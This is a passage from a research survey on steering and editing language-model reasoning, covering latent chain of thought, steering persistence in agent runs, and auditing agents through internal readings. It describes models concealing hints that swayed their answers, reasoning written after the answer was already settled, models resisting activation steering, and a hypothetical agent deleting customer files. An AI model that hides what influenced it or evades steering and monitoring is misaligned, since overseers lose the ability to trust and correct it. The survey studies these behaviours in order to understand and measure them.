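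This result is better evidence of where each token gets its information than of how far the effects of an edit spread. Kudo and colleagues kept the rest of the written reasoning fixed and let the model generate only the token they were testing. A patch to "B = 2 + 3" therefore could not affect the answer as an early edit normally would, by leading the model to write a new value for B.

The findings were quite different when the input offered another way to reach the answer. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited structured steps that fully determine the result. In a chemistry-grading task, the model marks six to eight weighted criteria as true or false and then gives a score. In a code task, it lists the values of a program's variables line by line and then gives the program's output. The experimenters changed some of these entries and checked whether the new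 result followed from them:

| Model | Grading, no edit | Grading, after edit | Code, no edit | Code, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 44% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 86% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 83% | 74% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 60% | 47% |

Larger Qwen models mostly followed edits better in the grading task, where models needed the criteria to calculate the score. In the code task, the largest of the twelve models followed edits least, apparently because it could run the program from the source code and ignore the edited values. Without edits, however, its answers agreed best with its steps, so agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer does not reliably predict whether the answer will follow an edit. Greater capability can also weaken this kind of control, although in the lookup task the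 more capable model followed edits more often.

Somov and colleagues closed most of the gap by having the model pass its steps to a program that calculated the result. In most cases, fewer than 3% of answers that had agreed with the original steps then failed to follow an edit. They attribute much of the original gap to the difficulty of the calculation, but in the code task they see evidence that the models had bypassed the steps. The program removes both problems because it calculates exactly and doesn't receive the original input. The model only has to copy the edited steps, so this result doesn't show that it can reason from them.

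Telling the model to trust the edited steps did not always help. For Qwen3 8B, the share of cases with agreement both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 63% in grading but fell from 31% to 21% in a fact-checking task. Training on pairs of responses in which the preferred one followed the edit raised the share in grading to 73%. In fact-checking, the share after this training was 29%, even though the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%.

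Most models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This would matter to anyone trying to repair a model's reasoning by hand. However, the experimenters could make corrections only in problems where the model had already made a mistake, and those problems were probably harder.

### Steps written after the answer has settled

Even a perfect edit to a reasoning step won't change the answer if the model has already settled on one and no longer uses that step. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal state. They counted the answer as settled once this probability passed 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer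 had appeared in the text yet.

The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems but 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task. In 58% of about 168,000 mismatches, the internal reading barely changed while the text continued. The researchers interpret this as the model continuing to write after its answer has settled.

To check this, the researchers also changed the text at these steps. Replacing it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. In another test, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut the reasoning short at one of these steps than at a random step. This comparison is harder to interpret, because steps after the answer has settled probably come later in the text, and a later cut leaves more of the reasoning.

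The timing of an edit therefore matters separately from the number of steps that remain. In Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the last written values influenced the answer most, but on a task where the answer settles early, the last steps may have no influence. Li, Yang and colleagues also found that the internal reading and the text tended to agree least where written reasoning improved accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42), although the planning task accounted for much of this. Written reasoning can evidently help a model reach an answer without showing when the model reached it.

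One study found no sign that Qwen3-4B used written reasoning at all, although Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane had found heavy reliance on it in the same model. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning. They measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer dropped, and compared this with the drop from patching the same number of random other tokens:

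index = (reasoning drop − random drop) / (reasoning drop + random drop)

The researchers set the index to zero when the random patches do more harm or when both drops are tiny. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the index for Qwen3-4B was zero at every layer.

The two results are compatible. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used 20 questions, supplied the supporting text themselves, and described prompts that end with the correct answer. A model may also know the answer to a general-knowledge question without reasoning, which was impossible with the invented names. They point out that the index can be zero at a layer because later tokens have already attended to the reasoning in lower layers. On 20 school mathematics problems, they found index values from 0 to 0.87 in an older model, DialoGPT-large, so reliance on the text can vary widely even within one task.

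### Which sentences direct the reasoning?

Long reasoning contains plans, doubts and checks as well as intermediate values. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of measuring how much each sentence matters. The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences.

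An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. By this measure, sentences that carry out calculations matter most, because they change the immediate answer most. But a calculation may follow almost inevitably from an earlier decision. To account for this, Bogdan and colleagues had the model finish its reasoning 100 times with the original sentence in place, and 100 times from just before it. From the second group they kept only the runs in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. They then compared the final answers:

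importance = D_KL[ p(answer, different sentence) ‖ p(answer, original sentence) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits needs four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. In the thirteenth sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually leads it to 19. Keeping that sentence greatly increased the share of correct answers. Demanding an answer right away did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

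A calculation can have a low importance score even if later steps use it. If the model rewrites "5 × 4 = 20", it will probably write 20 again, so the score doesn't show what inserting a false 24 would do. The score measures how far a sentence shifts the distribution of answers, without reference to a target answer. It can therefore suggest where an edit might have a large effect, but not whether the effect would be precise.

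Two internal measures gave partial support. Some attention heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The researchers also blocked attention to one sentence at a time, as Dalton did with written carries, and measured the change in each later sentence. The results correlated only weakly with the resampling measure (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Blocking and resampling need not agree closely, because blocking is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling includes effects that pass through other sentences.

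### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models reason without writing their intermediate steps as text. In latent chain of thought, the model feeds a hidden vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. Each vector can hold much more information than a word, but researchers can't read it directly or change it by editing text.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a training method called CODI. It trains one model in two modes: a teacher that writes out its steps, and a student that produces a fixed number of hidden vectors and then answers. Training pulls the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's. The main model had three layers and six hidden steps, and its task was to update a number repeatedly:

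s_1 = x_1

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the intermediate value is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. The final step gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, so the answer is 39.

On such two-hop problems, a probe could read the intermediate value at all six hidden steps. To find which steps affected the answer, Liang and Pan changed an input so that the model answered wrongly, then restored activations from the correct run. When they changed the second input, restoring activations at the marker that opens the hidden steps recovered every correct answer. Restoring them at the first hidden step recovered about 80%, and at the second, about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring them at later hidden steps recovered none. They also inserted activations from a problem with a different intermediate value and the same last input. This changed the answer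 mainly at the marker and the first two hidden steps, so an edit at a step where a probe could read the value would often have failed.

When Liang and Pan changed the last input, the 4, restoring the hidden steps had no effect, but restoring the position where the model answers recovered every correct answer. The model seems to compute 22 in the hidden steps, copy the 4 directly from the prompt, and combine them at the end. Editing the hidden steps can therefore change the 22 but not the 4.

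In three-hop problems, both intermediate values were readable. In longer problems, including those with 31 hops, only the last one or two were. Giving the model between 1 and 20 hidden steps did not make the earlier values readable. Restoring activations could still partly undo a change to an early input, and worked better for later inputs, so some information about the early steps remained. But an experimenter had no readable series of values to edit one by one.

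The number of hops does not fully explain this change. Some multiplications modulo 50 discard information. Multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, because 80 leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 50. In general, multiplying by x sends d different values to the same result, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and 50. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 discard information, so the answer usually depends only on the last few inputs and a rough summary of the early steps. No multiplier discards information modulo 41, which is prime. With that modulus, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a second task, where they could directly set how many steps discarded information.

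In an experiment that counts changed answers, an unchanged answer can look like a loss of control even when the model used the edited value correctly. For example, if an experimenter changes an intermediate value from 3 to 8 and the next step multiplies by 10 modulo 10, the result is 0 either way. To test control over a long chain, the experimenter has to choose edits that would still change the correct answer after every remaining step.

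Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, measured how a disturbance spreads from one hidden step to the others. They compared CODI with Coconut, which feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, and used both methods to train models with up to 4 billion parameters. When they replaced one of six hidden steps with zeros, several models changed their answers to 10–20% or more of school mathematics problems. On common-sense questions, the share mostly stayed below 10%. Zeros don't imply any particular new answer, so these changes count only as disruptions.

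To trace the spread, they zeroed step t and read the model's predictions for the correct answer at a later step s:

W(t→s) = average of D_KL[ p_s without the edit ‖ p_s after zeroing step t ]

They did the same with models that wrote their reasoning, treating each written step as one unit. Disturbing a written step mostly affected the next one, so the steps formed something close to a chain. In the hidden steps, the strongest effects often skipped ahead, and in Coconut they often went straight from an early step to the last. So if an experimenter edits hidden step 3, information from step 1 may still reach step 6 directly and support the original answer. The measure only captures effects on the prediction of the correct answer, so it could miss a change to an intermediate value that has not yet affected that prediction.

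## Does steering hold through long answers and agent runs?

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent can take dozens of steps, calling tools and reading their results. People who steer such systems usually want to change the model's manner, such as how often it expresses doubt or how politely it writes. A steering vector that reduces doubt serves the same purpose throughout the answer. Content is harder to control with a steering vector, because the number or plan the model should be using changes as the work proceeds.

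An experimenter can edit a model's internal state once near the start of an answer or repeat the edit throughout. If a repeated edit still works late in the answer, that shows the model remains sensitive to the edit, but not that the effect of any single edit lasted.

### Removing doubt at every paragraph break

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered reasoning models to spend less time checking their own work. The method uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko took 35 points in a single solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to start a paragraph with a word such as "Wait" or "But". Each description ended with a prediction of the coming text. Vitenko replaced this with a prediction of an ordinary next step, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and averaged the 35 differences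 into a direction N of unit length. While the model reasons, the method adds N at paragraph breaks:

h ← h + α‖h‖N

At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation. Adding it shortened the model's output on the GSM8K school mathematics problems by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points from 90.3%. Random vectors of the same size did not shorten answers.

An earlier test measured whether the effect wears off. It used 120 questions, mostly from GSM8K, and a direction built in the same way from 297 solutions. Vitenko added the direction at every paragraph break and counted the paragraphs that opened with an expression of doubt:

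| Position of paragraph | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th–10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11th–15th | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16th–20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21st–30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st–50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Steering removed 99–100% of detected doubt at every position. Steered answers are shorter, so fewer reach the 50th paragraph, and the last rows of the table probably come from the harder questions. The detector matches only English words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". In one example, the steered model still checked its result but no longer announced the check, and on competition problems the steered 1.7B model switched to Chinese in 37% of its answers. The model therefore doubted and checked somewhat more than the table shows.

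### Do repeated edits build up?

A transformer stores information about earlier tokens in an attention cache so it doesn't have to reprocess them for each new token. An edit below the top layer changes what goes into the cache, so it can affect every later token. Over a long answer, many small disturbances could add up. According to Vitenko, *Prompt-Activation Duality*, a 2026 paper by Kang, Liu and colleagues, found that editing every token makes a model's output incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

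To test for such a build-up, Vitenko ran 789 steered answers, about 1.9 million tokens, through the model twice with the text held fixed, once with the same edits and once without them. Immediately after a paragraph break, the edits typically changed the probability of the next token by a factor of about 800. Everywhere else they could act only through the cache, and 99.1% of those tokens changed in probability by less than 20%.

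The two findings are compatible. Paragraph breaks make up only 3–5% of tokens, which Vitenko suggests may be why these edits don't accumulate. Vitenko also tested single answers, not conversations. At about 36 edits per answer, an agent that wrote 50 such answers would undergo around 1,800 edits, far more than this test covered.

The fixed-text comparison also helps explain the table. If edits in the cache hardly affect later tokens, steering in the 50th paragraph probably works because of the edit at the break just before it. Earlier edits contribute mainly through the text they led the model to write.

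### One edit at the start

Some steering effects persist after the edit stops. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, added a steering vector at either the last prompt token alone or that token and the next four, then let the model continue unedited. They compared this with steering throughout the answer, in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, changing sentiment, writing politely, and giving the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box or in plain text.

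The short edits often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave and did less damage to accuracy on other questions. They also affected the format of the final answer, which the model writes only after its reasoning. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, a 2025 paper, had proposed starting with strong steering and fading it during the answer as a compromise for multi-step reasoning. Some of the fading schedules Zhu and Zhu tried gave more control than the short edits, but none was also consistently better at preserving accuracy.

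Part of their explanation is that one strong edit can imitate several weak ones. Suppose a later token gives attention weight a_i to position i. Adding λr at a set of positions S has about the same effect on one attention head's output as adding βr at a single position j, if

β = λ (Σ_(i∈S) a_i) / a_j

If five positions receive equal attention and λ is 0.1, a single edit needs a strength of 0.5 to match continuous steering. In a test that replaced 128 weak edits with one strong one, the predicted strength gave the closest match of the strengths tried. The formula assumes that the edit hardly changes the attention weights. It also applies to only one later token at a time. Because later tokens attend to position j to different degrees, a single edit can't match continuous steering exactly throughout an answer.

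Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect persists in the model's internal state or in the text it writes. In one of their examples, steering the last prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry", and the refusal that followed could have come from that word alone. Running the same text with and without the early edit, as Vitenko did, would distinguish between the two explanations.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's mathematics, with one vector at one layer in each experiment. A vector at the last layer changes only the scores of the next token, because no later layer can process it and nothing of it enters the cache. It can therefore affect the rest of the answer only through the text the model generates. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such a vector still produced more than half of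 the improvement from full training. It mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without steering raised accuracy by 10–11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

The text a model writes can also end the effect of steering, even if the edit is repeated. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the topic of a question. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often. Silencing 26 internal features reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, so the recovery depends partly on identifiable components.

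Some kinds of format also don't respond to steering. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built steering directions from questions with and without an instruction, then applied them to new questions without the instruction. With the best internal method for each model, answers followed 34–39% of the instructions on Gemma and Qwen and 28% on Llama, compared with 90–96% when the prompt included the instruction. Writing in lowercase was among the easier changes. No internal method got any of the three models to end an answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" That ending requires the model to produce specific words at a specific point, whereas a general habit like lowercase can start with the first word.

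### How a steering vector changes across layers

Within a single run, a steering vector also has to pass through the layers above it. Sinii and colleagues measured what becomes of it. For each input x, they compared the activation at layer ℓ with and without a vector s_i added at an earlier layer i:

Δ(x) = F_ℓ(x; s_i) − F_ℓ(x)

They then measured how similar the direction of this shift is across inputs, and how similar it is to that of the vector that training had found for layer ℓ itself. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

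In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shift was nearly the same across inputs one layer after the edit, with a similarity of at least 0.8. It then varied more with the input, though the similarity stayed above 0.3, and became more uniform again towards the end of the network. The shift's similarity to the later layers' own steering vectors fell quickly to almost zero. The pattern was much the same in Llama 3.1 8B.

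Vectors at many different layers improved accuracy by similar amounts, but these measurements suggest that an early vector doesn't simply turn into the later one. By the final layer, the effects of vectors from all earlier layers had become similar to one another (at least 0.75), while the last layer's own vector pushed in a quite different direction (about 0.21). Steering at different layers can therefore improve the same behaviour in different ways.

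If an experimenter steers at layer 10 and looks at layer 20 for the direction that would be used to steer there, the edit may seem to have disappeared even though it still affects the answer. The experimenter has to measure the shift directly by comparing runs with and without the edit. The answer may also still depend on the vector itself, as it did when Shih and colleagues subtracted function vectors at later layers.

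### Can steering make the reasoning correct?

Steering a model to choose the correct next step would have to change the content of its reasoning, not just its manner, such as how much doubt it shows. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for a direction that would make a model's reasoning correct. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on ChainSearch, a version of the Countdown numbers game in which the model has to combine six numbers to reach a target, writing out each calculation and each time it backtracks. Because the model was small, they could test directions at many layers, components and positions in the text.

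Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. Calculating 10 × 50 = 500 keeps the target reachable, because 500 − 75 = 425. Calculating 6 × 75 = 450 makes it unreachable unless the model backtracks. The experimenters could therefore label every intermediate state exactly, as well as the final answer.

Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct well above chance early in the reasoning, and very well near the end. Steering along the probe directions did not help. The experimenters also tried steering with the average difference between correct and incorrect runs, and with vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely. When they steered attention heads, the two best results on 256 test problems each corrected five wrong answers, but one spoiled three correct ones and the other spoiled four. Steering all 22 heads along the probe directions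 corrected three answers and spoiled seven.

Using 512 problems, they then compared steering once before the first calculation, before every calculation, and both before every calculation and after each resulting or restored state. Steering more often changed more answers, but the additional changes were mostly for the worse. Steering at several kinds of position did the most harm.

The edits did affect the model's behavior, changing how long it reasoned, how often it backtracked, and whether its final expression was well formed. They probably failed because a fixed vector for "correct" contains no information about which calculation to choose, unlike an edit that changes 21 to 31. The model needs to choose 10 × 50 in the example and something else in the next problem. The result comes from one very small model, but a larger model would have the same difficulty.

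Vitenko found a related problem when steering models away from doubt. Some checks repair mistakes, and steering with a fixed direction suppresses these along with the rest. Steering did not reduce accuracy on the easiest of five levels of mathematics problems, but lowered it by 8.2 percentage points on the hardest. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points across four models with up to 235 billion parameters.

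A probe on the activations could predict fairly well, at a paragraph break, whether the model was about to begin a check that would correct its answer. Vitenko used this probe to skip the edit at breaks where such a check seemed likely. This preserved no more accuracy than skipping the same share of breaks at random, and it saved fewer tokens. A direction built only from unnecessary checks was almost identical to one built from useful checks, so the direction can't separate the two kinds.

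### Do steering vectors transfer to other tasks and models?

An agent meets many kinds of task in one run, so a steering vector built on one kind has to work on others. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether vectors for honest reasoning do. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models often choose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The experimenters added the steering vector at every generated token to try to make the reasoning mention the hint.

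Steering worked reliably only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models. In that model, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), 10 on BBH (reasoning problems), and 6 on GPQA (difficult science questions).

The source of the vector mattered much less. A vector built on one dataset had about the same effect on a second dataset as a vector built on the second, and the same held across kinds of hint. Four ways of constructing the vector also gave similar results. In Qwen3.5 9B, vectors built on datasets where steering had no effect still worked on GPQA. Whether a vector works or fails on one task therefore doesn't show how well it will work on another.

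With steering, Gemma 3 12B chose the hinted answer on MMLU about as often as before (35% of the time, up from 32%), which is some evidence that steering does not simply draw the model's attention to the hint. The share of these hinted answers that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. Accuracy fell by up to 7 points, and slightly more answers were repetitive or incoherent. Mentioning a hint is not enough for honesty, since a model can mention a hint that did not influence it.

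Transfer between models is less predictable. Vitenko used fitted linear maps to carry the direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter model to three larger Qwen3 models. With the strength tuned for each model, the direction shortened answers by 30–35%. Sinii and colleagues moved their vectors between closely related models without such maps. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, vectors from the base version produced 94% of the improvement that the model's own vectors did. But vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse. Anyone who updates the model behind an agent should therefore test its steering vectors again.

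### Steering decisions about tools

An agent has to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly, or say that it can't help. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered single decisions of this kind. They trained a classifier to recognise a particular mistake from the model's activations, and added a steering vector only when the classifier detected it.

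When a model has four possible actions, steering it away from a wrong one can lead it to another wrong one. In 87 test cases, Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have declined. Steering it with a chosen vector changed 52 of these decisions, 38 to the correct action and 14 to a different wrong one. None of 59 random vectors of the same size did as well, so the vector's direction mattered.

Steering can also spoil correct decisions even when it produces a net gain. In Phi-3.5-mini, it increased the number of correct decisions by 55 overall, but it spoiled 52 of the 93 correct decisions that the classifier had wrongly flagged. It must therefore have corrected about 107 others.

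Cai and colleagues studied such decisions in longer interactions. They built steering vectors from 8,100 pairs of responses to single requests, each pair contrasting a suitable action with an unsuitable one. They applied the vectors in 600 multi-turn conversations in which the model makes real calls to simulated tools. In a third of these, the model has everything it needs. In another third, the user has left out a detail that the model must ask for, and in the rest, a tool is missing at first and becomes available later. A conversation counts as a success only if the tool calls achieve the right result and the model behaves correctly at the turn where something is missing.

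| Model | No steering | Instruction in the prompt | Best internal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Each model's best method raised the number of successful conversations from 50 to 63 for Qwen, from 18 to 42 for Llama and from 3 to 7 for Gemma. The best method differed between Qwen and Llama, and choosing the best of several after the test somewhat overstates the benefit of steering. The larger problem is that these models fail at least 89% of the conversations with or without steering. More capable models could respond to steering quite differently.

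In a simpler test with one follow-up turn, one steering method led Qwen to the right first decision slightly more often than prompting did (42.0% against 40.5%). But when the user then supplied the missing detail or tool, the steered model completed the task less often than the prompted one (16.3% against 24.5%). A vector that encourages the model to ask a question may still discourage it from acting once it has the answer. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is a plausible risk whenever the right decision changes between turns.

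In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) tried to steer an agent towards success in general. They used Llama 2 7B agents in two text-based worlds, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, with tasks such as cleaning a tomato and putting it on a shelf. To judge a single step, they let the agent finish the task many times from that point and measured how well it did. Probes could then distinguish successful from failing steps, and in preliminary experiments, steering towards the "success" direction improved the agent's results. Similar directions did not help in ChainSearch. The tasks and models differ too much to identify the reason, but a general push back towards sensible behaviour may help an agent that has begun to search for a drawer that doesn't exist.

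### Do agents drift away from their instructions?

Even without an edit, instructions and plans can lose their influence during a long run. Research on this measures what a model does, or how it responds to earlier text, so it is only indirect evidence about edits.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted noticeably from its assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation with itself. Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), identified a direction in the activations along which models drift from their usual assistant character. Their remedy, activation capping, limits this drift at every token. When they replayed conversations that had gone wrong, capping reduced harmful replies, such as those that reinforced a user's delusions. These are case studies in which the user messages were fixed, but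 they show that an edit at every token can help over many turns. Capping may also change the activations less than adding a constant vector does, since it should leave them unchanged while the model stays in its normal range.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how strongly a written plan affects an agent's later computation. They had Llama 3.1 70B write a plan near the start of 80 ALFWorld tasks. They then replayed the same actions and observations with the plan removed from the history, and compared the activations just before each action:

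contrast = 1 − cos(h_with plan, h_without plan)

The average contrast was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, about a quarter as large. An 8-billion-parameter version of the model showed a similar drop. The drop doesn't mean that the model lost the information in the plan, because removing the plan also shortens the history, and the agent's later thoughts can repeat parts of the plan in both versions of the history. In a smaller test with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over the run.

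They also tested what happens when an agent's history is too long and the software deletes old messages:

| What the software keeps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The full history | 56.7% |
| The system prompt and four recent messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus reminders of the plan when a probe calls for them | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan did not make up for the loss of the other messages. An agent apparently needs a record of what it has done and seen as well as its plan. Each figure comes from 150 runs, but Mehta and Datta no longer had the individual results, so they could not calculate margins of error.

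Another approach is to intervene only when an agent goes off course. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate "steering agent" to counter goal drift. A fast process that uses little compute decides when to intervene, and a slower one works out how. The system also improved agents built on models it had not been trained with. The results suggest that a system can learn when to intervene, but they don't show how long an edit to a model's activations would last.

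### What follows for an agent of 50 steps

None of these experiments edits one value and follows it through 50 steps of an agent's work, so the advice below is inferred from shorter tests.

Suppose an agent reads at step 3 that its budget is $300, and an experimenter changes its internal representation of the budget to $500. If the agent spends $200 at step 10, it should have $300 left, but reapplying the $500 edit at every step would overwrite that correct balance. Repeating an edit makes sense for behavior that can stay the same throughout the run, such as caution before deleting files. A value that the agent updates should be edited once, and again only if the agent reverts to the unedited value.

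When steering manner, it is probably best to repeat an edit where the model decides the behaviour, such as at paragraph breaks when steering doubt, or at the token before a tool call. Making fewer edits may prevent the build-up that occurs when every token is edited. If the right behaviour changes during the run, the edit should depend on the situation. For example, a vector that makes the agent ask for missing details should be turned off once the user has supplied them.

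An early edit to a value is most useful if it changes what the agent writes. Software that runs agents often sends the whole text back to the model at each step. If it doesn't keep the attention cache, the model recomputes its activations and the edit is lost. A sentence such as "The budget is $500" survives because it is part of the text. It can also survive the deletion of old messages if the agent has put it in its notes.

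Tool results and notes can also restore the original value. If the agent reopens the budget file at step 20, or rereads a note from before the edit, it will see $300. When both numbers are in the text, the agent may notice the conflict and look for the source of the error, much as GPT-OSS-20B usually corrected false sums in its reasoning. The experimenter should list every place where the original value is stored and check the agent's behaviour after it reads each one. Changing the file as well would make the edit last, but the experiment would no longer test internal control alone.

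To check an edit, the experimenter can copy the run just before the edited step and continue it with and without the edit. Both copies have the same history, so any consistent difference in the next action comes from the edit. The experimenter should then classify that action as the one the edited value implies, the original one, or something else. For example, if the edit raises a spending limit, a $400 purchase should be possible only with the edit, and a $600 purchase should be impossible in both copies. The $600 test is needed because an agent that had merely become more willing to spend would pass the $400 test.

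The experimenter also has to count the correct decisions that steering spoils. In Li and Li's tests, steering Qwen2.5-7B corrected 92 of 548 decisions and spoiled 13. At the same rates, a run with 50 decisions would gain about eight correct ones and lose about one. With Phi-3.5-mini, the run would gain about ten and lose about five. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, so it has less to gain from steering, and a single spoiled decision may do serious harm if it sends a payment or deletes a file.

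It takes many checks at individual steps to estimate how well an edit will last through a whole run. If an edit survives 300 steps without a failure, the experimenter can be about 95% confident that the chance of losing it at each step is below 1%. But if that chance were 1% and independent at each step, only about 60% of edits would survive 50 steps. Showing that at least 95% survive 50 steps would take about 3,000 steps without a failure, or 60 complete runs.

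## What can an auditor conclude from internal readings of a long run?

An auditor usually starts from an action and looks for its cause, whereas an experimenter makes an edit and follows its effects. Suppose an agent cleaning up a server is told to delete temporary files, keep customer files and move legal files to an archive. It inspects a folder at step 12 and deletes it at step 30, but the folder held customer files. The Jacobian lens shows the word "temporary" at step 12. The auditor would like to conclude that the agent deleted the folder because the model had mistaken its contents for temporary files.

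That conclusion needs three premises, and each needs its own evidence:

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Temporary" is readable at step 12 | A readout that finds the concept here, but not in similar runs where it should be absent |
| The model uses the concept at step 12 | An edit to the concept that changes what the model computes next, in the predicted way |
| That use affects the deletion at step 30 | Continuations of the run with and without the edit, compared at step 30 |

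It makes sense to check them in this order. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly treats the monitoring of written reasoning as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. One failure can trigger several warning signs, so the earliest broken condition best indicates where monitoring first went wrong.

Even fairly strong evidence for each premise can leave the conclusion weak. If the auditor is 90% sure that the concept is readable, 80% sure that the model uses it if it is readable, and 70% sure that this use, if it occurs, affects the deletion, the conclusion has a probability of about 50%.

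Dependence between steps weakens the inference further. Suppose "temporary" is readable at all 18 steps from 12 to 29. This looks like 18 pieces of evidence, but the later readings may all come from one note that the agent wrote at step 12 and kept rereading. If n readings have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 18 and ρ = 0.5, that is fewer than two. An earlier step can also cause both the reading and the action. A message at step 5 that says "old logs can go" might make "temporary" readable at step 12 and separately lead to the deletion.

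A long run also gives an auditor many chances to find a suspicious word by accident. A run of 30 steps with 500 tokens each, read at 25 layers with ten words per reading, produces 3.75 million words. An auditor who already knows what the agent did will find some that fit, so it is safer to choose the words and positions before looking at the readings.

### Depth and distance in a bracket model

Dalton's probes could read carries, but edits could rarely control them, and nobody knows how Olmo 3 adds. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used a task with fewer unknowns. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to complete sequences of nested brackets. After "( [ {", the only closing bracket that can come next is "}", because "{" is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Depth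 is the number of open brackets, which is 3 here. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs.

Probes could decode all three quantities early in training. To test whether the models used depth and distance, the researchers removed the directions the probes used to read them. Removing the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and removing a few distance directions had almost none. Removing random directions did more harm than removing the same number of distance directions.

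The models used attention to find the bracket to close. In the second layer, each closing position put about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. When the researchers blocked that one connection in the harder versions, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection. In runs with corrupted input, restoring clean activations before this attention step corrected none of the answers, while restoring them after it corrected all of them.

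But interventions on the vectors that determine where attention goes showed that depth and distance both help to direct it. An auditor who had only removed the probe directions would have wrongly dismissed both quantities as irrelevant.

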